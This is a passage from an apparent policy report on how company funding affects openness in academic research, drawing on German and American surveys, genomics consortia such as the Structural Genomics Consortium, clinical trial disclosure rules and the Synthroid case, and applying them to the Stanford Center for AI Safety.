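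A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Klyman and colleagues propose two kinds, one legal and one technical. Under the legal one, a company would agree not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The legal risk is real, since people have used American computer crime and copyright laws against security researchers. Under the technical one, a company wouldn't suspend or slow down the accounts of vetted researchers because of their tests. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

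Companies have a fair objection to the technical version, because a researcher studying how a model helps with malware can make requests that look just like a malware writer's. Klyman and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers approve researchers in advance, or at least hear their appeals after a suspension. The protection would depend on obeying the law and the company's disclosure policy, and a researcher might have to justify her conduct in court. The disclosure policy would therefore need a time limit, like the ones universities put on sponsors. Otherwise a company could promise not to sue and still require researchers to keep a flaw secret until it chose to fix it. A time limit would not settle whether some flaws are too dangerous to publish at all.

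A safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers access to unreleased models or a company's internal records. Researchers need the developer's agreement for that, and the developer can ask for something in return, such as the control over publication that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought from outside evaluators. Stanford's rules would let a research group accept a 90-day review by either company as part of a sponsored project, but not a veto. A private evaluator has no such rule, and may have to choose between accepting the company's terms and not seeing the model.

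## Do company-funded academics disclose less?

Academics who take company money report publication delays and bans much more often than academics whose outside money comes only from other sources. It is harder to establish how much of this difference the money causes, because companies and researchers choose each other. Company-funded academics don't appear to write fewer papers overall, so counting papers doesn't reveal whatever they hold back.

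### How often researchers report restrictions

In 2008 the Centre for European Economic Research, a German institute, ran an online survey of researchers with doctorates at German universities and nonprofit research institutes. *Delay and secrecy*, by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (working paper 2011, journal article 2015), analysed 1,060 of the replies. The survey asked whether funding from an outside sponsor, public or private, had led to a complete ban on publishing research, a partial ban, or a delay under a contract. Researchers also gave their total outside funding for 2002 to 2006 and the percentage that came from companies.

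Of the 856 researchers with outside funding, 341 had some from companies. Half of these reported no restriction, 9% reported a delay but no ban, and 41% reported a partial or complete ban. Among the 515 whose outside money came only from other sources, 85% reported no restriction, 7% a delay and 7% a ban.

The gap appears in every field. The shares below follow from the averages that Czarnitzki and colleagues publish for each group.

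| Researchers reporting a partial or complete ban | Some company funding | Other outside funding only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41% of 341 | 7% of 515 |
| Engineering | 60% of 129 | 31% of 51 |
| Natural sciences | 40% of 73 | 2% of 177 |
| Social sciences | 34% of 44 | 5% of 126 |
| Life sciences | 20% of 95 | 7% of 161 |
| University staff in any field | 31% of 219 | 7% of 306 |

The last row is the most relevant to a university group. Part of the overall 41% comes from places like the Fraunhofer Society, a network of applied research institutes, where 30 of the 40 company-funded researchers reported a ban.

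These are shares of people, not papers, so a professor with one blocked paper out of fifty counted the same as one who could publish almost nothing. The survey also didn't ask which sponsor had imposed the restriction, so a researcher with money from both a company and a ministry may have been reporting a restriction imposed by the ministry.

Three surveys of American life scientists, run by David Blumenthal and colleagues between 1985 and 2000, also linked company funding to less disclosure. As Czarnitzki and colleagues summarise them, academics with at least one company-funded project were more likely to report that a company owned their results, read their papers before publication, delayed them or kept some information secret. But a 2007 study of biomedical researchers by Walsh and others found no relationship between industry funding and whether scientists met colleagues' requests for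 research materials and other inputs.

### Why the two groups may differ anyway

Company-funded academics can be more likely to have held back a paper even if the funding itself has no effect. Suppose 100 academics develop products and 100 do theory. Whoever funds them, 40% of the developers have had to hold back a paper because their work involves trade secrets, compared with 10% of the theorists. Companies fund 80 of the developers and 20 of the theorists. Of the 100 company-funded academics, 34 have held back a paper (32 developers and 2 theorists), compared with 16 of the other 100 (8 developers and 8 theorists). The company-funded rate is about twice as high only because more of those academics develop products.

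This selection problem can also hide a real effect. Suppose 100 prolific academics would each write ten papers a year without company money, 100 others would each write four, and taking company money reduces anyone's output by one paper a year. Companies like prolific researchers, so they fund 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The company-funded academics then average 7.8 papers a year and the rest 5.2. A survey would show company-funded academics publishing 50% more, even though the money reduced the output of everyone who took it.

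The German data contain some selection of the first kind. Engineers made up 38% of the company-funded researchers but only about 10% of those with other outside funding, and engineers reported more bans regardless of who funded them. With the same mix of fields as the other group, the company-funded group would have had a ban rate of about 34% instead of 41%, so the difference in fields explains about a fifth of the gap. Researchers within a field can also differ in ways the survey may not record.

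Czarnitzki and colleagues tried to control for such differences in three ways. First, they compared researchers with similar budgets, jobs, institutions, fields, and numbers of papers and patents.

Next, they allowed for the possibility that people who seek outside money already care less about openness. They used one equation to predict who had outside funding, partly from age and gender, which didn't seem to affect publication restrictions directly. They used a second to estimate how the company share of the budget affected restrictions among those who had funding. The estimated effect shrank by 18% but remained clear. A 10% increase in the company share, apparently meaning ten percentage points, raised an average researcher's chance of a delay or ban from 25.3% to 29.7%.

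This correction accounts for the decision to seek any outside money, but not for the choice of a company over a government agency, which is the choice in the example about product developers and theorists.

The third method dealt with that choice more directly. Czarnitzki and colleagues used an instrument, which is something that pushes researchers towards company money but has no other connection with secrecy. They chose researchers' opinions of how transparently referees had judged their proposals for European Union grants, along with gender. A scientist who distrusts the referees might turn to companies instead. The estimated effect was about two and a half times as large as in an ordinary comparison of the same 542 researchers, but it had a very wide margin of error.

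The instrument was also weak, scoring 5.3 on a standard measure of strength for which economists usually want at least 10. It may not have been independent of secrecy either, since a scientist whose work is close to a product could get worse reviews for a public grant and also have more to hide. Czarnitzki and colleagues accept that they can't "unequivocally" call the relationship causal. But a hidden difference between the groups would have to be large to explain a gap as wide as 41% to 7%.

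### What companies may do under their agreements

Researchers can also study secrecy by looking at what funding terms allow. *For Knowledge and Profit* (Cohen, Florida and Randazzese, 1996) reports a Carnegie Mellon survey of directors of American research centres that universities ran with companies. These centres were a large part of academic science. Cohen, Florida and Goe had earlier estimated that the centres had more than 12,000 faculty members in 1990, according to a grant summary on Grantome.

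Companies could delay publication at 52.5% of the centres. More than a third let them require researchers to delete information from a paper before submitting it, and 31.1% allowed both. Half of the centres that got most of their money from industry let companies require deletions, compared with 30% of the others.

According to Cohen and colleagues, 41.5% of centres also limited what information researchers could share with the public, and about 29% limited what they could share with professors at other universities. At 13.4% of centres, faculty sometimes couldn't discuss a project freely with colleagues in the same centre. A rule that protects only the right to publish wouldn't remove these restrictions.

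The survey measured what centres allowed, so a centre counted as allowing delays even if no company had ever asked for one. The directors also answered a question about deleting "information", which could mean a company's own trade secret or an inconvenient finding. Stanford lets sponsors remove their trade secrets but not inconvenient findings. In GAO's 2003 survey, few universities knew of a sponsor that had overstepped its permission to delay.

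Companies have reported using these powers. Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 210 life-science companies in 1994. According to Cohen and colleagues, 82% of those that supported academic research sometimes required the academics to keep information confidential while the company filed for a patent. Some 58% typically required more than six months of secrecy, whereas the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, recommended 30 to 60 days. Nearly half (47%) had occasionally wanted information protected for longer than a patent filing takes. Companies had little reason to exaggerate their own secrecy, so these answers are fairly strong evidence that long delays were common in the life sciences at the time.

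*The Fine Print of Collaboration* (Lie, Egelie and colleagues, 2025) classified the contracts behind 484 collaborations that the Research Council of Norway had helped to fund. In the most common type, the university owned the inventions, but the company had the right to exploit them and could restrict disclosure. A smaller group resembled open science, and another gave companies most of the control.

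Norwegian projects with a larger share of public money had less company ownership but not fewer limits on publication. In the German and American results, however, restrictions rose with the company's share of the funding. One possible reason for the difference is that every Norwegian project was a collaboration with its own contract, and a company negotiating a contract may ask for the usual review clause whether it pays 20% or 60% of the cost. In the German survey, many researchers had no company sponsor at all.

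Copenhagen Business School's *Large study* explains that Norwegian projects with many partners of different kinds usually had fewer restrictions, because no single partner could set the rules alone. Christoph Grimpe, who worked on both the German and the Norwegian research, points out that the parties settle how open a project will be when they sign the contract, before anyone knows the results. He recommends national standard contracts, so that universities don't have to raise the subject in every negotiation.

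### Do company-funded academics publish fewer papers?

Simple counts suggest that company-funded academics don't disclose less. In the German survey, they reported 26.6 journal articles on average, compared with 21.5 for researchers with only other outside funding. But within the company-funded group, researchers who had faced no restriction averaged 34.6 articles, while those who had faced a ban averaged 15.0. Bans may have reduced output, but many of the researchers who faced them were also engineers, who may write fewer journal articles. Czarnitzki and colleagues suggest another explanation, that productive scientists care more about publishing and can more easily refuse a sponsor's terms.

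American surveys found similarly mixed results. In Blumenthal's 1994 university survey, academics with modest industry funding were more productive than colleagues with none, but those who got a large share of their money from companies were less productive. In the Carnegie Mellon data, centres that gave companies patents or exclusive licences produced about 10% fewer papers than centres that didn't, and two to three times as many commercial outputs. In robotics, energy and biomedical research, however, centres that gave companies stronger rights produced more papers.

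None of these comparisons removes the selection problem, since companies may pick the best researchers. *The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production* (Hünermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens, 2026) uses a better comparison from Eurostars, a European grant programme for projects led by small and medium-sized companies. University scientists can join these projects. Experts score each project out of 600, but each country pays only for its own participants. If a country has used up its budget, a project with a partner there gets nothing, even if a lower-scoring project with partners elsewhere gets a grant.

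Two projects of similar quality can get different funding decisions for reasons unrelated to the scientists. Hünermund and colleagues followed 682 lead scientists whose projects scored between 400 and 520, about half of whom received funding. They measured how each scientist's output changed after the application and compared the changes between funded and unfunded scientists.

The funded scientists published about 3% more papers than they otherwise would have, but this could easily have been chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 13%. The number of papers they wrote with a company co-author rose by 25%, while the number of other papers stayed the same. The average scientist in the study wrote only 0.4 papers a year with a company, so the increase is roughly one extra joint paper per decade. Judging by their keywords, journals and abstracts,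 the scientists didn't move to new subjects.

Other studies have linked company ties with higher academic output. Hünermund and colleagues cite several, including a later version of *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions* by Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2017). One explanation is that a company partner can take over the commercial work, leaving the academic more time for research. Companies can also suggest new problems, or supply equipment and ideas that the academic uses in other projects.

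The Eurostars and German results are compatible, because papers can come out late without becoming fewer. If a scientist writes four papers a year and delays each by six months, then after the first six months they will still publish about four a year. A count of papers also won't show whether a scientist left out the most valuable detail. And the academics' grants came from governments, so the companies were research partners rather than funders.

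*Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, linked the grants of individual researchers at 22 American universities to their patents, papers and later careers. It studied the effects of large, temporary cuts in federal funding for narrow fields, which an individual researcher could hardly have caused. After a cut, researchers in the field published less, patented more and were less likely to start high-technology companies. The lost papers tended to be of higher quality than average.

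*The Color of Money*, an earlier version of the research by Babina and colleagues, found that private money made up for the fall in the federal share and had the opposite effects from federal money. It concluded that private funders' wish to own the results affects what happens to academic work. The increase in patents supports this conclusion, because losing money wouldn't by itself give researchers more to patent. The fall in papers is weaker evidence about company money, since the disruption of losing a grant could also reduce publications. Patents also describe inventions publicly rather than keeping them secret.

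Eurostars gave academics extra public money and a company partner, and their other papers didn't suffer. After the federal cuts, by contrast, private money replaced public money, and publications fell. Company money may therefore harm openness less when it adds to a secure public budget than when a laboratory needs it to survive.

### What carries over to pooled fees and computer science

The German survey doesn't separate contracts from gifts and membership fees. Most of the bans probably came from contracts, since neither a gift nor membership of a Stanford affiliates program lets a company stop a paper. The 31% for German university staff is therefore a poor predictor for projects that rely on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's membership fees. It is more relevant to separate contracts that the same professors may sign, although the rate for those should also be below 31% because Stanford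 bans publication vetoes.

Pooling money from several companies doesn't guarantee openness. Many of the centres in the Carnegie Mellon survey had several corporate members, yet more than half allowed delays. The Norwegian finding suggests that having many partners helps, because each one has less bargaining power. The Stanford Center has three corporate members, so it would get less of this protection than a program with twenty. It relies more on the university's written rules, which apply regardless of the number of members.

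Companies may also have little wish to hold back research from a program of this kind. Cohen and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which companies rated affiliates programs as particularly ineffective sources of useful research. Those that still paid did so for goodwill or to meet students and faculty. A company that joins to recruit loses little when a paper is published. It could feel differently if the paper reported a dangerous fault in the company's own product, but surveys about patents and trade secrets don't really cover that situation.

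The Eurostars study offers the closest evidence on computing. Among its 182 scientists in information and communication technology, papers with company co-authors rose by about 40% after funding, with no clear change in total papers. The increase was larger than in other fields, but the groups were too small to show that the difference was real. Many German engineers reported bans, and some of them may have been computer scientists, but the survey used only four broad fields, so we can't tell how many.

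These studies count papers, patents, restrictions and contract terms, but not released code, datasets or trained models. An academic could publish every paper on time, keep all the code private, and still look completely open by these measures. The biomedical study of requests for materials found no effect of industry funding, but it is a rough parallel, because a laboratory that hands over a sample on request does less than one that posts its code for everyone.

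Researchers could measure code release directly by recording the funders acknowledged in a large set of AI papers and checking which papers came with working code. Comparing papers by the same professor under different funders would remove much of the selection problem, because the professor's general attitude to sharing would be the same in both groups. If 70% of the papers without company money had code and 60% of those with it did, a study would need roughly 350 papers in each group to detect the difference reliably. One centre would take a long time to produce that many. The acknowledgements would also have to be specific enough to sort the papers by funding, and those in the Marabou paper are not.

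## How do other sciences treat results that companies paid for?

Since the 1990s drug companies have paid for gene and protein data on the understanding that anyone, including their competitors, could use it. They have also left unwelcome clinical trial results unpublished, and medical journals and governments responded with rules far stricter than the Stanford Center for AI Safety's. The Center's membership program resembles the gene and protein projects, because companies pay and the public gets the results. But a study of whether a company's product is dangerous is more like a drug trial, because the sponsor may lose money if the results come out.

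### Merck's public gene sequences

In the early 1990s, several companies were collecting expressed sequence tags, which are short pieces of code from human genes that are active in some tissue. A tag helps researchers find a gene but reveals little about what the gene does. The drug company SmithKline Beecham had agreed to pay up to $125 million for rights to develop genes that Human Genome Sciences discovered, according to the biotechnology news service BioWorld. Pfizer subscribed to the private database of another genomics company, Incyte.

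In September 1994, Merck and Washington University in St. Louis announced a public collection of gene fragments, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive. Merck paid for the sequencing and kept no rights to the data. It gave the cost only as "several million" dollars, and outsiders guessed as much as $10 million. Kenneth Fasman, who worked on a genome database at Johns Hopkins University, said $10 million would exceed the annual funding of any genome centre in the country.

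BioWorld reported that Merck promised to release the data as soon as the university had processed it, though it set no deadline in days. Merck also promised to share the clones, the physical copies of the DNA that other laboratories would need for experiments. A rival database, in which Human Genome Sciences and SmithKline had an interest, had stricter terms. Its users could publish sequences only if they added scientific value to them, and the two companies kept an option to license patentable discoveries.

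Merck kept its promise. Its first delivery to GenBank, the US government's public sequence database, contained 15,000 sequences. The total had passed 245,000 by spring 1996, according to Human Genome News' *Merck Gene Index Update* (1996). BioWorld later reported 366,592 sequences from about 50,600 genes.

Merck described gene sequences as research tools that should be widely available. It made its profits from drugs, and it could look for new ones more easily if scientists everywhere had the sequences. Intel reasoned similarly when it paid for free software and sold chips. Randy Scott of Incyte instead said that Merck was a couple of years behind its competitors and wanted to spoil SmithKline's investment. Shares in Human Genome Sciences fell by about 8% on the day of the announcement, but BioCentury's *Merck's move met with disdain* (1994) reported that several genomics companies dismissed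 the project as too late and too small to hurt them. Either motive would have led Merck to release the data, since the data could harm SmithKline only if others had it.

### The Bermuda Principles

Publicly funded laboratories soon adopted a much more exact rule. In February 1996, leaders of the main laboratories in the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda. They agreed to release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably within 24 hours, and to send finished sequences to public databases immediately. This left the laboratories no time to write a paper or prepare a patent application before release.

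The Bermuda Principles had force, though they weren't law, because the laboratories depended on a few large funders, including the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. These funders made rapid release a condition of their grants, so a laboratory that held back data could lose its next grant.

Under the rule, the scientists who produced the data risked having someone else download it and publish the first analysis. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, funders and researchers reaffirmed rapid release but asked users to respect the producers' interest in publishing first. AI researchers who release code or a dataset before their paper take the same risk.

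### The SNP Consortium

In April 1999, ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust set up the SNP Consortium to map single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. Researchers use SNPs to look for genes that affect disease or the response to a drug. The Wellcome Trust supplied $14 million of the budget of about $45 million, and each company supplied about $3 million.

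The companies all needed the same map. If each had made its own, they would have paid for the same work ten times, and a smaller company could still have patented thousands of SNPs and charged everyone to use them. The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years, and a map it published with the Human Genome Project in 2001 contained 1.42 million.

The consortium released SNPs in batches after researchers had located them on the genome, rather than following the 24-hour rule. Its members got the data at the same time as the public. Unusually, the consortium filed patent applications to prove when it had found each SNP, but never intended to enforce a patent. The filing dates made it harder for anyone else to claim the same SNPs.

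This gives stronger protection than publication alone, but it costs more. Intel's university centres published what they could have patented. Publishing would probably be enough for an AI safety group too, since a dated paper or code repository also shows who had an idea first.

### The Structural Genomics Consortium

The SNP Consortium was the model for the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which began work in 2003. The SGC's scientists determine the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins. Most medicines work by attaching to a protein, so a chemist who knows a protein's shape can design a molecule to fit it.

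The companies supplied only a small part of the initial money. Aled Edwards, who has led the SGC from the start, puts the first budget at about $100 million for four years, 90% of it from governments and charities (slides, *Creating (and managing) consortia*, 2023). AstraZeneca and Pfizer had helped develop the idea, but GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) was the only company that committed money at first. Novartis and Merck joined in 2007. The consortium had nine company members for its 2020–2025 phase, according to SGC's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*.

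A member that donates 5 million euros has the right to nominate proteins for study, appoint someone to the board and place its own scientists in the consortium's laboratories. It can also work with the consortium on chemical probes, molecules that researchers use to find out what a protein does. Members therefore have more formal power than the companies that join the Stanford Center, but no right to keep the results to themselves.

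SGC's *Open Science Policy* bars the consortium and its scientists from filing patents on the outputs of its projects. Members and outsiders may still patent what they later invent using the published data. The policy covers all research a scientist does during an SGC appointment, whoever pays for it, while the Stanford Center's promise about results covers only member-funded work. An SGC scientist who wants to do closed research for another sponsor must ask the consortium's board for permission. If the board refuses, the scientist must turn down the project or resign.

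The policy is weaker on timing. Once the SGC has disclosed an output, it must "promptly" release the related data and protocols through free public databases, but the policy sets no deadline. The SGC tells the public that it releases results immediately.

Production targets probably did more than this wording to prevent delays, because the funders were paying for public structures and an unreleased one would have been of little use to the consortium. The funders gave the consortium a list of proteins and asked for 350 structures by mid-2007, and its scientists solved more than 450. In 2007 they promised another 650 and delivered 692. In *A conversation with Aled Edwards*, Edwards told the journalist Amy Donner that people would lose their jobs if the consortium missed its goals.

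### Why companies joined the SGC

According to Edwards, companies and universities were patenting protein structures around 1999, and drug companies feared a "patent thicket", in which a chemist would need permission from many owners before starting work. Making the structures public would leave everyone free to work with them. GSK also saw that several companies were solving the same structures separately.

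Edwards told Donner that a company could spend a dollar on its own research, or put it into the consortium and get at least $10 worth of research. Edwards headed the consortium, so he had a reason to make the return sound large, but the figure isn't absurd, because other funders provided 90% of the project's first budget. Membership also let companies work with academics without negotiating through university licensing offices.

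One objection was that competitors would get the structures free, and Edwards accepts that there is "some truth" in it. Academics objected that public money was paying for industry's work. When Edwards asks governments for money, they ask why industry doesn't pay for everything. He thinks many scientists would refuse to work with a consortium funded only by companies.

*The Structural Genomics Consortium* (Morgan Jones, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2014) identifies open access as one of the incentives for taking part. The evaluation was independent, but the consortium commissioned it (RAND, *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*). Most of the companies kept paying for results they could have had for free, and that is better evidence than either Edwards's arguments or the evaluation.

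Openness at the SGC stops well before a finished medicine, and companies compete over the drugs they develop from the shared data. *Target 2035*, a review of progress towards a research tool for every human protein, reports that some companies settle their patent position on a chemical probe before they share it. *Donated chemical probes for open science* (Müller, Ackloo and colleagues, 2018) describes an agreement under which seven companies each chose ten compounds to offer for unrestricted research.

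### How companies nominate proteins without revealing their plans

A company that asks for a protein's structure may reveal what it is working on. If the protein matters in asthma, competitors could guess that the company is planning an asthma drug. Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, studied how the SGC handles this problem. They found that companies could disclose their research problems through the consortium with little competitive harm, a process they called "mediated revealing".

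Suppose nine companies each nominate 20 different proteins, and the consortium combines them into one list of 180. A company that sees the list learns which 160 proteins interest its competitors, but not which competitor nominated each one. The consortium can then choose proteins from the list and publish their structures, while the companies keep their reasons for nominating them private.

The secrecy covers who wants a protein studied and, for a time, some of the proteins under consideration, but not the finished structure. The SGC's policy requires scientists to announce a project's general aims and expected outputs on the consortium's website when they begin, though they don't have to say which company suggested the project.

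The consortium made a similar distinction when it invited the public to nominate proteins for another of its programs. The University of Oxford, which collected the nominations, promised not to pass on people's details without their consent, but reserved the right to publish the list of nominated genes (SGC).

Secret target lists can waste money, because two laboratories may spend months on the same protein. Scientists at the first international structural genomics meeting therefore said that openly sharing information about targets was desirable, according to the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), one of the meeting's sponsors. Anonymous nominations also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether one company has shaped the agenda. This matters fairly little for protein structures, which are useful whoever asked for them. In AI safety, however, a reader might reasonably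 want to know that a competitor suggested a study of a company's product.

### Companies that pay for tests of their own products

Protein structures rarely embarrass the companies that paid for them, but Edwards describes another project, YCharOS, whose results can show that a sponsor's product doesn't work. YCharOS tests antibodies, which laboratories buy to detect particular proteins. Poor antibodies can mislead researchers, and Edwards blames them for contradictory papers about where one protein is found in the cell.

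Proper testing costs about $30,000 per antibody, but only 10% of the antibodies in company catalogues bring in at least $1,500, so few manufacturers would pay for it. YCharOS reduces the cost by testing several companies' antibodies side by side. The manufacturers contribute money and materials and discuss the data with the scientists every month. YCharOS then puts all the data on the public archive Zenodo without restriction. By January 2023 it had published 48 reports on 432 antibodies.

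The manufacturers can use good results in their advertising. They can probably tolerate bad ones, because each sells many antibodies and loses little if one fails. A company with a single flagship AI model has much more to lose from a poor safety result. The method could still work in AI safety if several developers agreed to the same tests in advance and none could withdraw after seeing its score.

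### The thyroid-drug study

In the late 1980s, Synthroid was the leading brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone that many patients take for life. Its maker, which belonged to the British company Boots, paid Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, about $250,000 to compare Synthroid with three competing products. Synthroid cost more than its competitors, so its maker had reason to hope that Dong would find it better.

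Dong's team gave 22 women all four products, each for six weeks, and measured the hormones in their blood. By the end of 1990 it had found that the products were equivalent, so most patients could switch to a cheaper one. The team later estimated that switching could save Americans $356 million a year.

Boots spent the next few years attacking the study and complained to the university about its methods and conduct, but the university's inquiries found only minor problems. In 1994 Dong sent the paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), which accepted it after review for publication in January 1995.

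But the contract required Dong to get Boots's written consent to publish, and Boots threatened legal action. The university's lawyers advised her not to contest the contract, and she withdrew the paper less than two weeks before it was due to appear. Nobody had stopped her from signing the contract, although the consent clause conflicted with the university's own policy.

Boots also had the data. Its employees published their own analysis in another journal without crediting Dong's team, and concluded that the products were not equivalent. A doctor who searched for the study would have found only the sponsor's version.

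The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in April 1996, and the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), put pressure on Knoll, the subsidiary of the German company BASF that by then owned Synthroid. Knoll agreed to let the paper appear, and JAMA published it in April 1997, more than six years after the study had ended.

A rule like Stanford's 90-day limit would have prevented the veto if enforced, but it would not have stopped Boots from publishing a misleading analysis. Dong's paper was the best answer to that analysis, and she could write it only because her team had the full data.

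### What journals require

In 2001 the editors of about a dozen leading medical journals responded to cases like Dong's with a joint statement. They expected authors to take responsibility for a trial, have access to its data and control the decision to publish. The editors belonged to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many other journals follow.

According to *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), the committee now advises researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the full dataset or their ability to analyse it, interpret it and submit a paper. An editor may refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled its publication. Drug companies use favourable papers in leading journals to market their products, so the risk of refusal gives them a reason to accept better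 terms.

But a journal can only reject a paper that someone submits, so its rules can't stop a company from withholding a whole trial. Suppose a company runs five small trials of a useless drug, and one gives an encouraging result by chance. If the company publishes only that trial, the paper can meet every condition on data and independence and will still mislead readers.

The editors therefore began to require researchers to register the main details of a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient, starting with trials that began after 1 July 2005. These details included the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main outcome to be measured. In the example, a reader could see that there had been five trials and ask about the other four. They could also notice if the researchers had replaced the original outcome with one that looked better.

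### Laws on reporting results

In 2007, the United States began legally requiring many clinical trials to be registered and their results reported. The organisation responsible for a trial generally has to post a summary of the results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. It can get more time if regulators haven't yet approved the product. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. The European Union also expects organisations to post results for most trials within a year of the trial's end.

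These laws require tables of results whether or not a paper has been published, so rejection by a journal doesn't excuse a delay. Stanford's 24-month exception for joint publication by several hospitals applies to papers, so it doesn't extend the legal deadline for the summary.

Compliance has been uneven. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined 4,209 trials that were due to report results under the American law. About 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all. The FDA had not fined anyone by then, and did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021.

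Universities have done worse than companies at reporting clinical trial results. In a 2018 *BMJ* study of the European trials register, Ben Goldacre and colleagues found that commercial sponsors had reported results for 68% of their trials that were due, compared with 11% for non-commercial sponsors. Large drug companies have staff to meet these deadlines, while a professor may have moved to another project or may not know about the duty. Removing company influence from an AI safety group therefore wouldn't ensure that it released its results on time.

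### What trial contracts allow

Restrictive terms remained common in the years after the Dong case. Kasenda and colleagues read the protocols, or detailed plans, of 647 trials with company involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 included an agreement about publication. In 393 (86%) of those, the company could reject a paper or at least review it first. Another 39 placed no limit on the researchers, and the other 24 referred to separate documents.

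The 86% includes both rights to reject a paper and rights to comment on it. Kasenda and colleagues originally tried to separate the two, but the wording was too ambiguous. The difference matters because most American universities would accept a short review but refuse a veto. Kasenda and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of 88 Danish protocols from 1994–95 and 2004, which found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half the trials.

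Readers of the papers rarely learned about these rights. Kasenda and colleagues found journal articles for 268 trials whose publication agreement they had seen, and 197 of the articles didn't mention it. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction. A paper's claim that its authors were independent is therefore weak evidence unless readers can also see the agreement, which they can't at the Stanford Center.

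All these protocols predate the 2005 registration rules, so sponsors may behave differently now. A Danish-led study published in the *BMJ* in 2018 surveyed academics who had led company-funded trials since 2014, and 80 of the 200 approached replied. Only a third of the 80 said that academics alone had the final say on the trial's design, according to Offord, in *Industry Partners Extensively Involved in Trials They Fund*. The study also found that companies often analysed the data without involving academics.

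Most of the academics found the collaboration useful. Nine reported a disagreement with the company, and three said it had delayed publication. These low numbers offer only limited reassurance, because the team chose its 200 academics from trials published in leading journals, which excluded any researcher whose sponsor had blocked the paper completely, as Boots blocked Dong's.

### How AI safety groups compare

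The Stanford Center has no equivalent for most of these rules.

| | Gene and protein projects | Clinical trials | Stanford Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Preferably 24 hours under the Bermuda Principles; "promptly" at the SGC | Usually one year for a summary of results | "Timely", with no number of days |
| Public register of studies begun | SGC projects appear on its website at the start | Registration before the first patient | None required |
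| Control of the data | Public databases | Journals expect authors to have full access | No specific promise about data |
| Penalty for non-release | Loss of grants; loss of an SGC appointment for breaking its policy | Journals may refuse papers; the law allows fines | Stanford could refuse the yearly renewal |

AI safety groups have good reason not to adopt the 24-hour deadline. A sequencing machine produces data in a standard form that other scientists can use at once, while a claim that an AI system is unsafe may take weeks to check. Some safety results could also help people cause harm, so any deadline would need exceptions. These reasons support a longer deadline, but the Center publishes no deadline at all. A deadline of one year after the last experiment would match the rule for trials, though an AI project often has no obvious last experiment. It would be easier to identify when researchers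 first present a finding to member companies. The Center could promise to release each finding within 90 days of that presentation, the longest delay that Stanford normally allows a sponsor.

A public register of studies would suit some AI research much better than the rest. A doctoral student may try 30 ways of finding faults in a neural network in a month, and most will lead nowhere. Registering them all would waste her time and give readers little useful information. Clinical trials also have an ethical reason for registration that most AI studies lack, because patients accept risks partly so that others can learn from the results.

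If the Center tested a named product, such as a member's driving software on 2,000 recorded scenes, it could first publish the software version, the number of scenes and its definition of a failure. The entry would take little time to write, and if no result appeared, anyone could ask why. For exploratory work, the SGC's short public description of each project would be enough.

Medical and AI researchers both have good reasons to keep some data private. Trial records contain medical information, so journals ask that the authors be able to see all the data but don't ask that all of it be public. AI researchers may have to protect personal conversations or test answers. An AI safety group could still refuse to put its name on a study unless its own researchers had seen every result, including the failed runs. Otherwise a company could send them only the outputs that made its model look safe.

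HHMI's rule on sharing data and software after publication applies to the sponsoring company as well as the laboratory, but not to clinical trials. An AI developer could fairly object to such a rule if it required releasing the weights of its main product, but would have less reason to object to sharing the prompts and the model's answers, which would let other researchers check the conclusions.

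Medicine's penalties are harder to copy in AI research. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a medicine, and it wants papers in respected journals to persuade doctors. An AI company can usually sell a model without either. If an AI conference refused papers written under restrictive contracts, the professor would lose a publication, but the refusal might not hurt the company.

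Universities and public funders have more power over the researchers. The Bermuda Principles worked because the funders controlled the next grant, and Stanford has similar power through its yearly renewals. Stanford could publish the release plans that programs already submit and delay renewal for any program that missed its own dates. Without a public list of projects, though, no one, including the university, would easily notice a missing result.

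## Does open release remove the sponsor's influence?

Open release removes part of the sponsor's influence, because anyone can check a published study for errors and use its code, whoever paid for it. It doesn't make up for studies that researchers decided not to do, and a sponsor can benefit from sound, public research on other subjects. Drug trials and the history of tobacco research are good evidence of this. Company money is clearly common among academics in AI, but its effect on their choice of subjects is much less certain.

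### What outsiders can check

A group that publishes its methods, code and results gives its critics the means to prove it wrong. Ford helped pay for Marabou, the program for checking neural networks. Anyone who suspects that Marabou is lenient towards Ford's systems can read the source code or check the same network with another tool. Because rivals can do this, researchers have a reason to be careful. A safety campaigner who distrusts Ford could also use Marabou to look for faults in a network obtained from a Ford car.

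The objection is that a funder can still affect which questions researchers study, which is called agenda influence. Suppose home robots have ten known hazards, and the company that sponsors a university group makes a robot that does badly on three of them. The group studies the other seven, correctly reports that robots fail in 1% of tests, and publishes all its data. If robots fail in 20% of tests on the remaining three hazards, the average over all ten is 6.7%, but nobody could work that out from what the group released.

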